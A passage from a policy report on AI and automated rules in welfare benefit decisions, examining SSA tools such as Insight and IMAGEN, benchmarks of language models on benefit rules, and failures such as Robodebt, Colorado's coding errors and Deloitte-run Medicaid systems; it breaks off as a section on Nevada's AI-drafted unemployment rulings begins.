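Examiners have good reasons to want help. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025), one person's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, and one study estimated that half the evidence repeats reports from earlier visits. The average wait for a first decision rose from 110 days in 2017 to 231 days in August 2024.

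*Quick Disability Determinations* uses a predictive model to pick out claims involving conditions that usually qualify, and the agency then fast-tracks them. This counts as scoring here because the model changes the order of the queue, not the evidence that examiners see. A false positive does little harm because an examiner still reads the claim. Claimants lose out when the model overlooks them, perhaps because they have a rare disease or could not afford the doctors' visits that would have documented a common one.

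The SSA's appeals office built a similar model for cases awaiting a hearing. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model put about 10% of cases in the likely-to-succeed group, although only 2.5–3% usually ended in a fully favourable decision. Staff moved these cases up the queue, but the agency did not show adjudicators the predictions because they might influence the outcome.

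*IMAGEN* (Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation) changes what examiners see by organising the medical records in a claimant's file and highlighting what it identifies as key evidence. Some state examiners use it for new claims, reconsiderations and reviews of people already receiving benefits. If it failed to highlight an important page, an examiner short of time might never read it.

In October 2024 the federal Technology Modernization Fund began investing almost $2 million in IMAGEN and the SSA's case processing system. The fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* lists forecast benefits, including more accurate decisions and potentially thousands of working hours saved a year. Hours saved would be a poor measure of a tool like IMAGEN, because an examiner can also save time by skipping a relevant page.

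### How Insight checks a draft decision

*Insight* starts from a decision that people have already drafted. In the SSA's hearing offices, a judge writes instructions, a decision writer turns them into a draft, and the judge reviews it. Insight comes in before the judge issues the decision:

1. The writer clicks a button, and Insight extracts the findings and reasons from the draft. Disability decisions follow a fixed sequence of five legal steps, so the program can predict where each finding will appear.
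2. It retrieves facts about the claimant, such as her date of birth, from the agency's case system.
3. It applies written rules and trained models to look for about 30 kinds of problem. One check compares the age-related regulation cited in the draft with the claimant's actual age.
4. It shows alerts with links to the relevant policies. The writer corrects the draft or dismisses the alert.

Insight does not recommend granting or refusing the claim, or tell the writer how to fix a problem. Users see an on-screen reminder that an alert is only a starting point for their own analysis. Analysts at the appeals office run the same checks on decisions that judges have already issued.

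Insight checks the decision's text against the agency's rules and case data but does not search the medical evidence, so it can catch a contradiction in the decision's reasons but not most omissions. If the judge's instructions leave out page 612, the draft refusing Rosa's claim can still be consistent, and Insight will have nothing to flag.

#### What the evaluations found

The main independent evidence is an audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). It describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which every appeals analyst could use Insight. Analysts who used it recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, against 0.7 for those who didn't. Adjudicators sent back 12.6% of the users' cases for more work and 21.5% of the non-users' cases. Users also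 took 4.7 fewer days per case, after the study filtered out some known causes of delay.

The gap in returned cases is large, but analysts chose when to use Insight and did so only 55–60% of the time. The gap may exist because more conscientious analysts used it more, or because analysts skipped it on difficult cases. Random assignment would have ruled out both explanations.

More recorded errors also don't necessarily mean that more real errors were found. A second internal study partly addresses this doubt. It found that more than 86% of Insight's alerts on two kinds of problem were correct. This figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how many errors Insight missed. One employee told the auditors that he had found several legal errors in a decision where Insight had found none.

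The auditors could not tell whether Insight improved decisions in the hearing offices or reduced the number that the Appeals Council sent back. The SSA had counted 6,636 uses between April and August 2018, including repeat runs on the same draft, but had not compared drafts written with and without the program. The agency's disability policy office had not reviewed the alerts either, so a writer who followed one might have misapplied the policy.

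Of the 274 users who answered the auditors' survey, 74% found Insight's alerts useful and 80% found them accurate. Only 82 said the program made them faster, while 98 noticed no change and 31 said it slowed them down. One explained that the feedback came after they had finished the draft, so acting on it meant rewriting. In 2022, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluation of Insight's effect on accuracy as limited.

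The hearing offices first made Insight compulsory only for decisions wholly in the claimant's favour, with plans to extend it to refusals later. This left badly reasoned refusals outside the compulsory check. Refused claimants have more to lose from an unchecked mistake, and although they can appeal, many never do.

### Why it is safer to check a draft than to write one

With Insight, a person reads the evidence and drafts a conclusion before the program flags anything. The draft is no worse if the program misses an error, and the writer knows the case well enough to dismiss a false alarm.

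A summariser is used before the caseworker writes her decision, so its omissions shape her view of the case. A supervisor who reads the same summary will have the same gap. A model that drafts the whole ruling also supplies the conclusion, which leaves the caseworker even less of her own work to compare it with. Software that checks the caseworker's own draft loses some of its advantage if she becomes careless because she expects it to catch her mistakes, a form of automation bias, but she still has to write the draft herself.

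*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) estimates what such checking might save in US food assistance. From October 2027, a state must pay part of its SNAP benefit costs if its payment error rate is 6% or more, so states are looking for ways to catch caseworkers' mistakes before payment. The study simulates two methods using records from federal quality reviews. In one, experienced staff check the cases that a risk model ranks highest. In the other, a language model compares the caseworker's entries with the documents and flags specific discrepancies, much as Michigan intends MiCARA to do.

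Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags, largely because of the assumptions used. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be right. Staff would need five minutes to check a flag and would fix a real error 80% of the time, so each correction would take about eight minutes (5 / (0.8 × 0.8)). Searching one part of a high-risk case would take ten minutes. Often there would be no error to find, and when there was one, the search would succeed only half the time. Combining the two methods still cost less under a wide range of other assumptions, but none of these figures came from a real system.

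The simulation also assumes that the AI cannot detect some errors. If an applicant never mentioned a second job, the documents probably contain no sign of it, and software that reads only the documents cannot flag it.

### Tests on benefits questions

Chatbots were unreliable in early tests on benefit rules. Nava PBC connected a language model to a database of state policies and found the model's accuracy "highly variable". Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* found that chatbots gave mixed results on food assistance and Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and that their wrong answers often sounded confident.

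The best models have since become much better at applying a clear rule to known facts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gave language models the text of legislation and an applicant's details in labelled fields, then asked whether the applicant qualified. The leading models it tested got every case right on two sections of the British citizenship rules. GPT-5-nano, a small model from 2025, scored 48.8% on the English-language requirement, about the same as guessing. An agency therefore needs to test the model it will use, which may be a cheaper one. The researchers also supplied the relevant facts, so the perfect scores do not show that a model could find them in Rosa's file.

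*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range, with 22,000 questions and answers generated from the British government's website on subjects that include benefits and taxes. It tests 11 models on factual accuracy, answer length and how often they decline to answer. For accuracy, it adapts FActScore, which splits an answer into separate facts and calculates the share that a trusted source supports. A measure of this kind can give full marks to an answer whose facts are all true but which omits an exception that applies to the person asking.

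#### A trial with caseworkers

Agencies also need to know whether caseworkers do better with the tool than without it. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote 770 difficult multiple-choice questions like those a caseworker might face, and experts verified the answers. They then ran a randomised experiment with caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles to measure how the accuracy of a chatbot's suggestions affects the caseworkers' own accuracy.

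The same researchers worked with Nava to evaluate a chatbot it had built for such caseworkers, using a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the most difficult cases. If that is a relative gain, a caseworker who used to get half the questions right would now get 70% right. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, the developer's own report by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, emphasises the benefit to newer staff. But use of the chatbot tended to decline over time, so an agency should not expect the full gain in daily work.

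This trial is better evidence than the comparison of Insight's users with non-users, because help was assigned at random. The participants were nonprofit caseworkers, who do not decide claims, so the result applies most directly to people who advise claimants. The multiple-choice questions stated the relevant facts and included the right answer among the options, so the trial tested knowledge of policy and not the ability to find a relevant fact on page 612.

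Results for fact-finding tools may be less encouraging. In another randomised trial, examiners used an AI fact-finding assistant on real past cases. It improved neither the quality nor the efficiency of their work, although they rated it highly and it had looked like a substantial improvement on historical practice. Good reviews from staff are therefore weak evidence that a tool leads to better decisions.

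### Pilots at the Department for Work and Pensions

The DWP is still trying out tools of this kind. Horton (2026) reports in *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge* that an official's proposal for a casework assistant won £50,000 of technical support in May. The assistant is meant to make benefit decisions faster and more accurate.

Britain's National Audit Office examined the department's wider approach in October 2026, using six examples. *DWP's approach to innovation* concludes that the department is "experimenting in valuable ways", with signs of better customer service and productivity. The examples include AI that helps to keep child maintenance payments flowing and AI that produces staff training materials. The auditors approved of piloting tools before using them more widely, but wanted the DWP to apply good practice more consistently and share what it learns.

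This is a favourable verdict on how the department runs experiments, but it does not show that AI makes benefit decisions more accurate, since a tool can raise productivity while leaving out evidence. A pilot of the casework assistant could measure accuracy directly by giving the same past claims to staff who use it and staff who do not.

### What an appeal can't reveal

Suppose IMAGEN omits page 612 and the examiner refuses Rosa's claim on the grounds that the evidence does not show any difficulty with sitting. Rosa appeals, and the judge finds the page and grants the benefit. But to the judge it looks as if the examiner overlooked the page, because nothing in the refusal or the medical file shows which passages the software showed the examiner.

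The judge therefore has no reason to ask whether the tool regularly misses physiotherapists' notes. It may be missing them for hundreds of other claimants, including people who never appeal. Rosa's own appeal may also fail if the judge relies on the same tool to read the file.

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that unaided caseworkers miss evidence too. Federal quality reviews of SNAP cases have a category for information that the household reported and the agency disregarded or failed to apply. Glaze and colleagues write that SSA adjudicators adopted shortcuts that usually but not always produced an acceptable decision. Before the agency worked to improve consistency, some of its judges granted 10% of claims and others 90%, a gap that differences between claimants can hardly explain.

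A 2026 audit described in the Empire Justice Center's *OIG Audit of Reviewed Administrative Sanction Cases* found errors by SSA staff and systems in 168 of 225 cases that staff had referred for possible penalties. This 75% rate shows how badly ordinary administration can go wrong, though it is not the agency's general error rate because these cases were unusual. Careful reading also takes time, and nearly 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for the SSA to decide their appeals.

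So the tool should be compared with the agency's own examiners. Suppose Rosa's examiner reads the whole file and notices each of the ten important passages 90% of the time. She finds all ten in only 35% of such files, against 60% for the tool in the earlier example. If both search separately and their misses are unrelated, they find all ten in 95% of files. In practice they will miss some of the same passages, because a badly scanned page is hard for both. Even so, the calculation supports using the tool as a second reader instead of a substitute for the examiner. But a full reading by the examiner uses up the time that the tool was meant to save. An agency could reserve full readings for files where the summary points towards refusal.

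### Testing on real files, linking to sources and logging

An agency should test an assistive tool on real files before caseworkers depend on it. Experts who have not seen the tool's output would read a sample of past files and list the evidence that matters. The agency would then measure how much of that evidence the tool found, and do the same for caseworkers working alone and caseworkers using the tool. The sample should include handwritten notes, poor scans and unusual conditions. The agency should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

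Each line of a summary should also link to the page it came from. If a line reads that Rosa "can sit without difficulty", the caseworker can open the page and check whether the doctor wrote that. Links help caseworkers catch invented or distorted statements, but not omissions. The tool could help with omissions by listing the documents the summary doesn't cite, so a caseworker would see that Rosa's physiotherapy notes were among them.

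Finally, the agency should log what the caseworker saw. For a summary, the log should include its text, the model version and the pages the caseworker opened. For a policy question, it should include the question and the answer. Running the tool again after an appeal may not reproduce what the caseworker saw, because the supplier may have updated the model, and a language model can generate different text from the same file. With a log, the SSA could trace Rosa's refusal to the missing page and look for other refusals with the same gap.

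Current records can fall well short of this. Before April 2018, the SSA had to go through the web server's logs by hand to tell which employee had used Insight. In August 2026, an MP asked the DWP what percentage of child maintenance cases its staff handled with help from AI. The department replied that trained caseworkers handle every case and remain accountable, and that it holds no data on the percentage (UK Parliament, *Children*, 2026). If one of its tools omitted evidence, the department might not be able to identify the affected cases.

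Logging has a drawback for staff, because a record of every page they open can also be used to monitor them. Glaze and colleagues suggest that managers could promise not to use the logs in performance evaluations. Caseworkers who trust that promise have less reason to click through pages just to look thorough, a habit that would make the logs useless. The agency could keep the logs from line managers, let auditors use them to study patterns across offices, and open an individual caseworker's log only when a claimant disputes the decision.

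## Decisions made by coded rules

Rosa's examiner could still have opened the file and found page 612, but when coded rules decide a claim, nobody has to look at the file. The outcome depends on how a programmer turned the law into instructions, often years before the claimant applied.

### How a statute becomes code

A hypothetical statute gives a childcare supplement to any parent who "normally works at least 16 hours a week" and lets her keep it if her hours fall for reasons outside her control. Officials first restate the law as *business rules*, a list of conditions in plain language. Programmers then turn the list into tables of conditions and results, which the computer works through for each claim.

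When a statute bases eligibility on the hours a claimant "normally" works, the programmer has to replace "normally" with a calculation. Ana worked 24 hours a week until her employer halved her shifts four weeks ago. If the program averages her last 13 weeks, she worked (9 × 24 + 4 × 12) / 13 = 20.3 hours a week and qualifies. If it averages her last four weeks, she worked 12 hours a week and doesn't. The statute allows either reading, and a court might one day choose between them, but the programmer has to choose one before the first claim arrives.

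Applying the exception requires asking why Ana's hours fell. If the form has no box for the answer, programmers may leave the exception out because that is easiest. Real statutes are more complicated. US food assistance law limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of benefits, with six exceptions that refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron warned that programmers might be tempted to code the three-month limit and omit the exceptions.

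The rules must also cover missing data. If an employer fails to report a week's hours, the program must either stop or fill the empty field, often with zero. With zeros filled in, a parent who worked 24 hours every week but whose employer missed two of the last four reports is recorded as averaging 12 hours and loses the supplement. A caseworker would probably notice the gap and phone the employer.

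Even an application form can change how the law works in practice. In 2005, Florida's online form had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such applications. Staff could not work around the omission because the form was the only way to apply.

A caseworker who misreads the statute gets her own cases wrong, and a colleague may correct her, but a coded mistake repeats in every matching case. If 4% of 200,000 recipients lost shifts last month, 8,000 parents could lose the supplement on the same day. Consistency also hides the mistake, because someone who compares the refusals will find that the agency treated everyone alike.

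### Citron's argument that programmers make law

Citron's main example is Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 wrong rules into the state's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. Others turned away pregnant women and denied food assistance to people with past drug problems. Some errors favoured claimants, such as one that gave food assistance to students who worked too few hours to qualify. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Caseworkers learned to enter false data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds.

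Most errors of this kind are accidental. Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), attribute them more often to mistakes or inattention than to design. Citron nevertheless argued in 2008 that the programmers were making law:

1. US federal law defines a rule broadly. The definition covers an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy.
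2. Code that departs from the statute sets a general policy for future cases, so it amounts to a new rule.
3. An agency that wants to make a new rule must usually publish it, invite comments and respond to them. Medicaid and food assistance come under this requirement.
4. Agencies had not published the code, so the public could not comment on the new rules and elected officials could not see them.
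5. Programmers were therefore making policy without the authority, the expertise or the procedures that rule-making requires.

Citron argued that an agency can adopt a policy even by mistake, because courts look at what the agency does. One federal appeals court found that an agency had adopted a binding rule because it had followed a supposedly non-binding statement in about 292 of 300 cases. The comparison with Colorado is imperfect, since that agency knew which statement it was following, while Colorado's officials did not know that their system was unlawfully refusing cancer patients.

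The Colorado statute also never changed, so a cancer patient who appealed should have won. That would not be true if the code had become law. Public consultation is also poorly suited to catching bugs, because nobody would have published the cancer rule for comment. Citron's argument works better for a term such as "normally", where the programmer settles a question that the legislature left open. In a consultation, parents with irregular shifts could have told the agency why four weeks is too short.

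### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia used the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had been overpaid benefits. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals. The system divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

Suppose a claimant named Mia was unemployed and received benefits for the first half of the year. She then found a job that paid A$1,000 a fortnight and stopped claiming. She earned A$13,000 that year, an average of A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

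| | 13 fortnights on benefits | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit received | Full rate | None |

If, for simplicity, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, earnings of A$500 would reduce it by A$200. The system calculates that Mia received A$200 too much in each of 13 fortnights and sends her a bill for A$2,600, although she owes nothing. The letter may look convincing even to her because the figure for her yearly income is correct to the dollar.

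Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. According to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026), data the departments already held showed that claimants' incomes were not this stable. Carney explains that the debts were unlawful because the law required actual fortnightly income, the scheme made claimants disprove debts that the government should have had to prove, and an average was not evidence of what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight. In November 2019, the Federal Court declared a debt raised in this way invalid. Some claimants had won before a tribunal by February 2017, but the scheme continued.

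Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. An earlier class action was settled for A$112 million. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another settlement, worth A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). It includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme's total cost now exceeds A$2.4 billion. The expected deadline for payment is the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed a bill in September so that the payouts will not be taxed or counted in income tests for benefits.

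The Royal Commission into Robodebt reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Some people went without food, and some killed themselves. The commission found that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The commission made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automation in government and a national body to audit it.

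Officials had compared tax and benefit records before Robodebt, but staff investigated the mismatches and could only get through a limited number. Automation removed both the investigation and that limit. A debt based only on an average would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had calculated it.

Robodebt also differs from Colorado's errors in that the program did what officials wanted. A tester who compared its results with the business rules would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the rules themselves. Only someone who compared the rules with the statute could have found it. Lawyers in the social services department did so in 2014, before the launch, and advised that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the scheme went ahead.

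### Arkansas and the algorithm nobody could explain

An expert can in principle trace the result of a coded rule, but this helps little if the agency has no such expert, as happened in Arkansas. Nurses there used to judge how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid would receive. When the state began using an algorithm to set the hours instead, thousands of people lost some of their care.

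Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that the state had not estimated how large the cuts would be. It also had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically" for more than a year and a half after it began using it. De Liban eventually figured out how it worked himself and found that it allocated care in "patently absurd ways".

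This account comes from the winning side's lawyer, but the state had every reason to explain the algorithm in court if it could. For the people affected, a simple program that nobody at the agency understood was no easier to challenge than a complicated one. A woman who needs help getting out of bed can't argue that her score is wrong if the official handling her case doesn't know how the score determines her hours of care.

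### The Medicaid systems that Deloitte runs

Mistakes can also spread between agencies that buy from the same vendor. Deloitte, a consulting firm, has contracts in at least 25 US states to build or run the systems that control access to Medicaid and other benefits. In 2024 three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to act against the company. Upturn's *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024) later added testimony from two federal trials. The groups oppose Deloitte, but much of their evidence comes from a judge's findings and the company's own project manager.

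The strongest findings concern Tennessee. Deloitte built the state's system, including its basic rules engine, from the one it had made for Georgia. When Tennessee moved Michael Hill's records to the new system in January 2019, the program put him in the wrong category of disabled claimant. The income rules for that category differ from those for the correct one, so the program calculated that he earned too much and began to end his coverage. The state did not correctly load the markers for two categories of disabled and widowed claimants until April 2023. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that "systemic errors" had kept disabled people from benefits they were entitled to, and called the state "lethargic" in fixing them.

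Florida law extended Medicaid for new mothers from two months after pregnancy to 12. Deloitte reprogrammed the system in 2022, but it sometimes reverted to two months. Officials knew about this by April 2023, and Deloitte took about another year to address it by displaying the date the pregnancy ended, so that caseworkers could remember to extend the coverage by hand. A call-centre supervisor told one mother that renewing her food assistance would probably cancel her Medicaid again.

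Texas ended coverage for about 100,000 eligible people because of system errors, according to federal officials consulted by the US Government Accountability Office. Some had returned their renewal forms, but the system treated them as if they had not replied because the agency had not processed the forms in time.

The evidence from Michigan is weaker. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* describes Marie Noon, who has a rare form of arthritis and applied in August 2025 under a scheme for disabled people who work. The scheme should have counted only half her earnings. The state's notice wrongly recorded that she was not disabled and earned too much, and she paid for her own medicines until the state approved her the following January. Her lawyer hears of two or three such denials a month. These reports justify an investigation but don't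 show how common the error is. Deloitte replied that it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" for disabled people, and the state was not aware of any widespread problem.

Michigan also enrolled some disabled people automatically in Plan First, a limited programme that covers only services such as contraception. Since January 2025 the system has had to check every other kind of coverage before it approves Plan First. The state says it did not make this change "to correct system errors". The order of the checks matters as much as their content, because a program whose conditions all match the law can still put a claimant in the wrong scheme if it stops at the first one that fits.

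### When the law changes and the code does not

Australia had another failure after Robodebt. Under its Targeted Compliance Framework, jobseekers must attend appointments, apply for jobs and meet other conditions to keep their payments. The law used to require officials to cancel or reduce payments when someone persistently failed to comply. In 2022 Parliament gave officials a choice, so that they could consider why the person had not complied.

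After the law changed, a computer system in Australia kept cancelling welfare payments under the old rules because nobody had updated it. Wong and Mitchell, in *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled*, report that 964 people lost their income as a result between April 2022 and July 2024. Another 45 automatic cancellations under a different provision brought the total to 1,009. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* concluded in 2025 that the cancellations were not lawful. The government had already paused them, and the employment department accepted all of the ombudsman's recommendations.

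The program was presumably correct until the amendment took effect, so a test at launch would not have caught the error. The cancellations were also few enough to escape notice, at 964 over 27 months, or about 36 a month nationwide. The same 2022 legislation required the head of the employment department to set up a framework of digital protections, but the framework still did not exist more than three years later.

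The amendment also shows a limit of coded rules. Parliament replaced "must cancel" with "may cancel" so that cancellation would not simply follow a policy decided in advance. A program of fixed instructions cannot exercise that discretion, because it can only apply such a policy.

### Consistency, speed and benefits without an application

Coded rules have advantages over caseworkers. Two people with the same facts get the same answer, whereas the US disability judges granted claims at very different rates. The answer can also come in seconds, when a family without food might otherwise wait weeks. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* notes that even the Royal Commission accepted that automation can improve consistency, accuracy and transparency "when done well".

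An agency can also fix mistakes in code more easily than mistakes by caseworkers. If 500 caseworkers each misunderstand "normally" differently, the agency has to retrain them all and may never find the claims they got wrong. With a program, the agency can correct the code once, rerun every past claim and list the people whose result changes, though it may not do so in practice.

The most valuable use of coded rules is probably paying people who never applied. Norway's welfare agency, NAV, automatically pays child benefit to most mothers who give birth in the country. It takes the facts from the birth registration, so the mother does not have to fill in a form. Parents whose situation is less clear, such as those who recently moved to Norway, still have to apply. The Dutch child benefit system is nearly as automatic, but parents have to check a prefilled application.

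Some American schools also use a program that compares the list of enrolled pupils with the list of families who receive certain benefits, and registers the matching children for free or cheaper lunches. Citron, a critic of careless automation, describes this as a fully automated decision. An error in the match might give a child a lunch that the family could have paid for, while a child whom the program misses can still apply.

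Coded rules suit child benefit because it depends on a few facts that the state already records, such as a birth and an address. They don't suit disability benefit, which depends on facts that no register holds, such as whether a claimant can sit for more than 20 minutes.

### May a program refuse?

These examples suggest a safeguard under which a program may grant a benefit, but only a person may refuse, reduce or stop one. Carney lists human oversight of adverse decisions among the reforms scholars have proposed since Robodebt. The main argument for this safeguard is that wrong refusals do more immediate harm to claimants than wrong payments do, and are harder to find.

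New Zealand's rules are a useful comparison, because they have strong safeguards but do not include this one. The Ministry of Social Development's *Automated Decision-Making Standard*, which the ministry updated in 2026, applies to any decision without substantial human involvement that could affect a person's eligibility, obligations or sanctions. It nowhere reserves refusals to people. Instead, the ministry must:

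- assess before launch whether the process will deny clients their correct entitlement
- tell each person the outcome, who is accountable and how to challenge it
- have people review any challenge, with the power to correct the decision and to look beyond the facts that the program used
- add substantial human involvement if it cannot sufficiently reduce bias.

The third requirement would have helped South African claimants, whose appeals went back to the same databases. The ministry follows a similar approach to the grant-only rule in one of its own uses, automatically renewing Jobseeker Support when a person meets all the criteria and there are no issues.

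However, the standard is weak in how it handles known risks. The official responsible for a process, called the Business Owner, can "accept" the legal risk of automating a discretionary decision. If monitoring finds a fault, the ministry may keep the process running while it corrects the fault, provided the Business Owner accepts the risk, even though the claimant is the one who may go without money. A stricter standard would require the ministry to stop adverse decisions until it had fixed the fault, as Australia eventually did with its cancellations.

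One objection to a grant-only rule is that a grant can conceal a refusal. Michigan's automatic enrolment in Plan First was formally a grant, yet it left disabled people without the full coverage they were entitled to. Similarly, a program that awards Ana £200 instead of £300 has refused her £100. The rule therefore has to cover any award below the maximum the claimant might qualify for, which makes it much less simple.

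Wrongly granting benefits can also hurt claimants, who may have to repay money they have already spent. The agency could reduce this harm by writing off debts its program caused, but doing so would cost money and require legal authority.

Delay is another problem, because a program that can only grant claims must pass the rest to a caseworker. These will often come from people with irregular work, foreign documents or incomplete records, who wait in a queue while simple claims are paid in seconds. This may still be an improvement, since automatic grants free up staff, but not if the agency cuts its staff by the same amount. The Public Service Association, New Zealand's largest union, raises this concern in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), warning that the ministry has lost hundreds of workers and lacks the capacity to monitor more automation.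 The union has an interest in its members' jobs, and by its own account the latest wrongful suspensions followed a hurried law change that "real people" had processed. Its point about monitoring is still sound, because every safeguard in the standard requires staff time.

Cost is a weaker objection to human review than it first appears. Spending half an hour on each of Robodebt's 794,000 debts would have taken officials nearly 400,000 hours, or about 250 staff-years, which is a small expense beside A$2.4 billion. But the reviews would have achieved nothing if managers had told officials to accept averaged income as proof.

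Some refusals also require no judgment. If a pension starts at 67 and the applicant is 45, review by a caseworker only adds delay. It would be reasonable to let a program refuse a claim when the refusal depends on a single undisputed fact, and to require a person to decide when it depends on missing data, a match between records or a word such as "normally". A person would then have had to decide the cases of Australia's jobseekers, because the law required someone to consider their reasons. This safeguard works only if the person actually examines the case, and it does not correct an unlawful business rule.

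### Legal review, test cases and published rules

The faults described here arose at different points, so no single check would have caught them all. In Colorado, the code conflicted with the business rules or the statute. In Robodebt, the business rules themselves conflicted with the statute. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, the code was not updated when the statute changed. An agency can check for each of these faults before anyone loses money.

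A lawyer should compare the business rules with the statute, line by line, and record who chose each definition and default. The lawyer also needs the power to stop the system's launch. Australia's departments had correct legal advice about income averaging in 2014, but it did not protect anyone.

Test cases show whether the program follows the rules. Citron proposed that independent policy experts write hypothetical claims, including unusual ones, and record the correct result for each in advance. The agency would run these claims through the program before launch, during the rollout and every time the policy changed. It could keep some secret so that the vendor couldn't write code merely to pass the test.

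The experts have to choose the cases deliberately, because random ones often miss rare errors. If a mistake affects 1% of claims, 300 random cases have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including an affected claim, but if it affects one claim in 10,000, the chance is only 3%. Testing every combination is impractical, since 20 yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million. A good set concentrates on the limits, the exceptions and the gaps in the data. For the invented childcare supplement, it would include a parent who works exactly 16 hours, one who has just lost shifts and one whose employer failed to report.

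The agency should also run the program on old claims that caseworkers have already decided, without changing anyone's payments. Arkansas would have learned from such a test how many people stood to lose care. Australia could have checked past investigations in which staff had collected payslips to see how often income averaging produced a debt that the payslips disproved.

Publishing the rules lets outsiders look for mistakes that the agency missed, but officials have resisted it. Texas refused to release part of the design of its Medicaid system, and the state's attorney general agreed that releasing it would reveal confidential client information. Citron answered that the code containing the eligibility rules doesn't include clients' details.

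In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a group that campaigns for open government, access to the source code of BOSCO. Electricity companies use this government program to check which customers qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio had asked for the code after finding that BOSCO was turning down some people who were entitled to the discount. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court treated the source code of a program that determines people's rights as information the public may have a right to see, and did not accept copyright or a general appeal to security as enough reason to keep it secret.

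Most claimants can't read source code and would get more from a plain list of the business rules. But the program may not follow the list. Florida correctly stated its policy of 12 months of coverage after pregnancy while its system was giving some women only two months. To check for such errors, experts need the code, or at least a public copy of the program that they can test with invented claims. Agencies' concern that disclosing risk scores would help fraudsters doesn't apply to these rules, because claimants are supposed to know the law that determines their benefits.

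### The agency and the vendor

When a system fails, the state and the contractor can each blame the other. Deloitte says the states own their systems, direct the work and decide the policies. Michigan was not aware of any systemic fault in a system that Deloitte has operated since 2006 under contracts worth about $768 million. In Tennessee, the plaintiffs sued the state official in charge of Medicaid, not Deloitte.

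The agency is accountable for the decision, whoever wrote the code, because it chose the definitions, has the legal power to grant or refuse benefits, and can switch the program off. To do these things properly, it needs someone on its own staff who understands the rules. A 2010 audit found that Michigan could not maintain its system independently because the contractor had not passed on the necessary knowledge. The state told KFF Health News that it can now do so.

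The vendor should be responsible for making the code match the rules it was given, and for telling other customers about faults it finds. Deloitte's bid for work in Michigan advertised "technical expertise drawn from across the nation". But when a lawyer asked the company's Florida project manager about Medicaid notices in other states, the manager replied that Florida had not asked the company to bring in that knowledge. State laws differ, so a correction for Tennessee may be wrong for Georgia. But if both systems were built from the same rules engine, someone should at least check whether a fault found in one also exists in the other.

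Payment terms also affect how quickly a vendor acts. Upturn and its partners allege that Deloitte routinely charges states extra fees, often significant ones, before making changes that protect people's coverage, and that these fees cause long delays. If so, the company earns money by correcting its own errors while claimants wait. A contract could require the vendor to pass the agency's test cases before it gets paid, correct its own mistakes for free, and notify every state with related code within days of finding a fault. The agency would still have to pay for updates required by new laws, and order them before those laws take effect.

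## Rulings drafted by a language model

Many unemployment appeals depend on whether a worker had "good cause" to quit or committed "misconduct", and a table of coded conditions cannot settle that question. Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), which runs the state's unemployment insurance, now uses a language model to draft rulings on appeals.

Elena, an invented claimant, worked as a cook at a Las Vegas casino. Her manager moved her to night shifts, and she quit because she had nobody to look after her son at night. The agency refused her unemployment benefits because she had left voluntarily, and she appealed. Nevada, like other US states, can pay benefits to people who quit for good cause. At the hearing, Elena testified that she had twice asked to stay on days, but her manager testified that she had never asked.

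### From the hearing to the signature

Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* and Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* describe the process, which would go like this for Elena:

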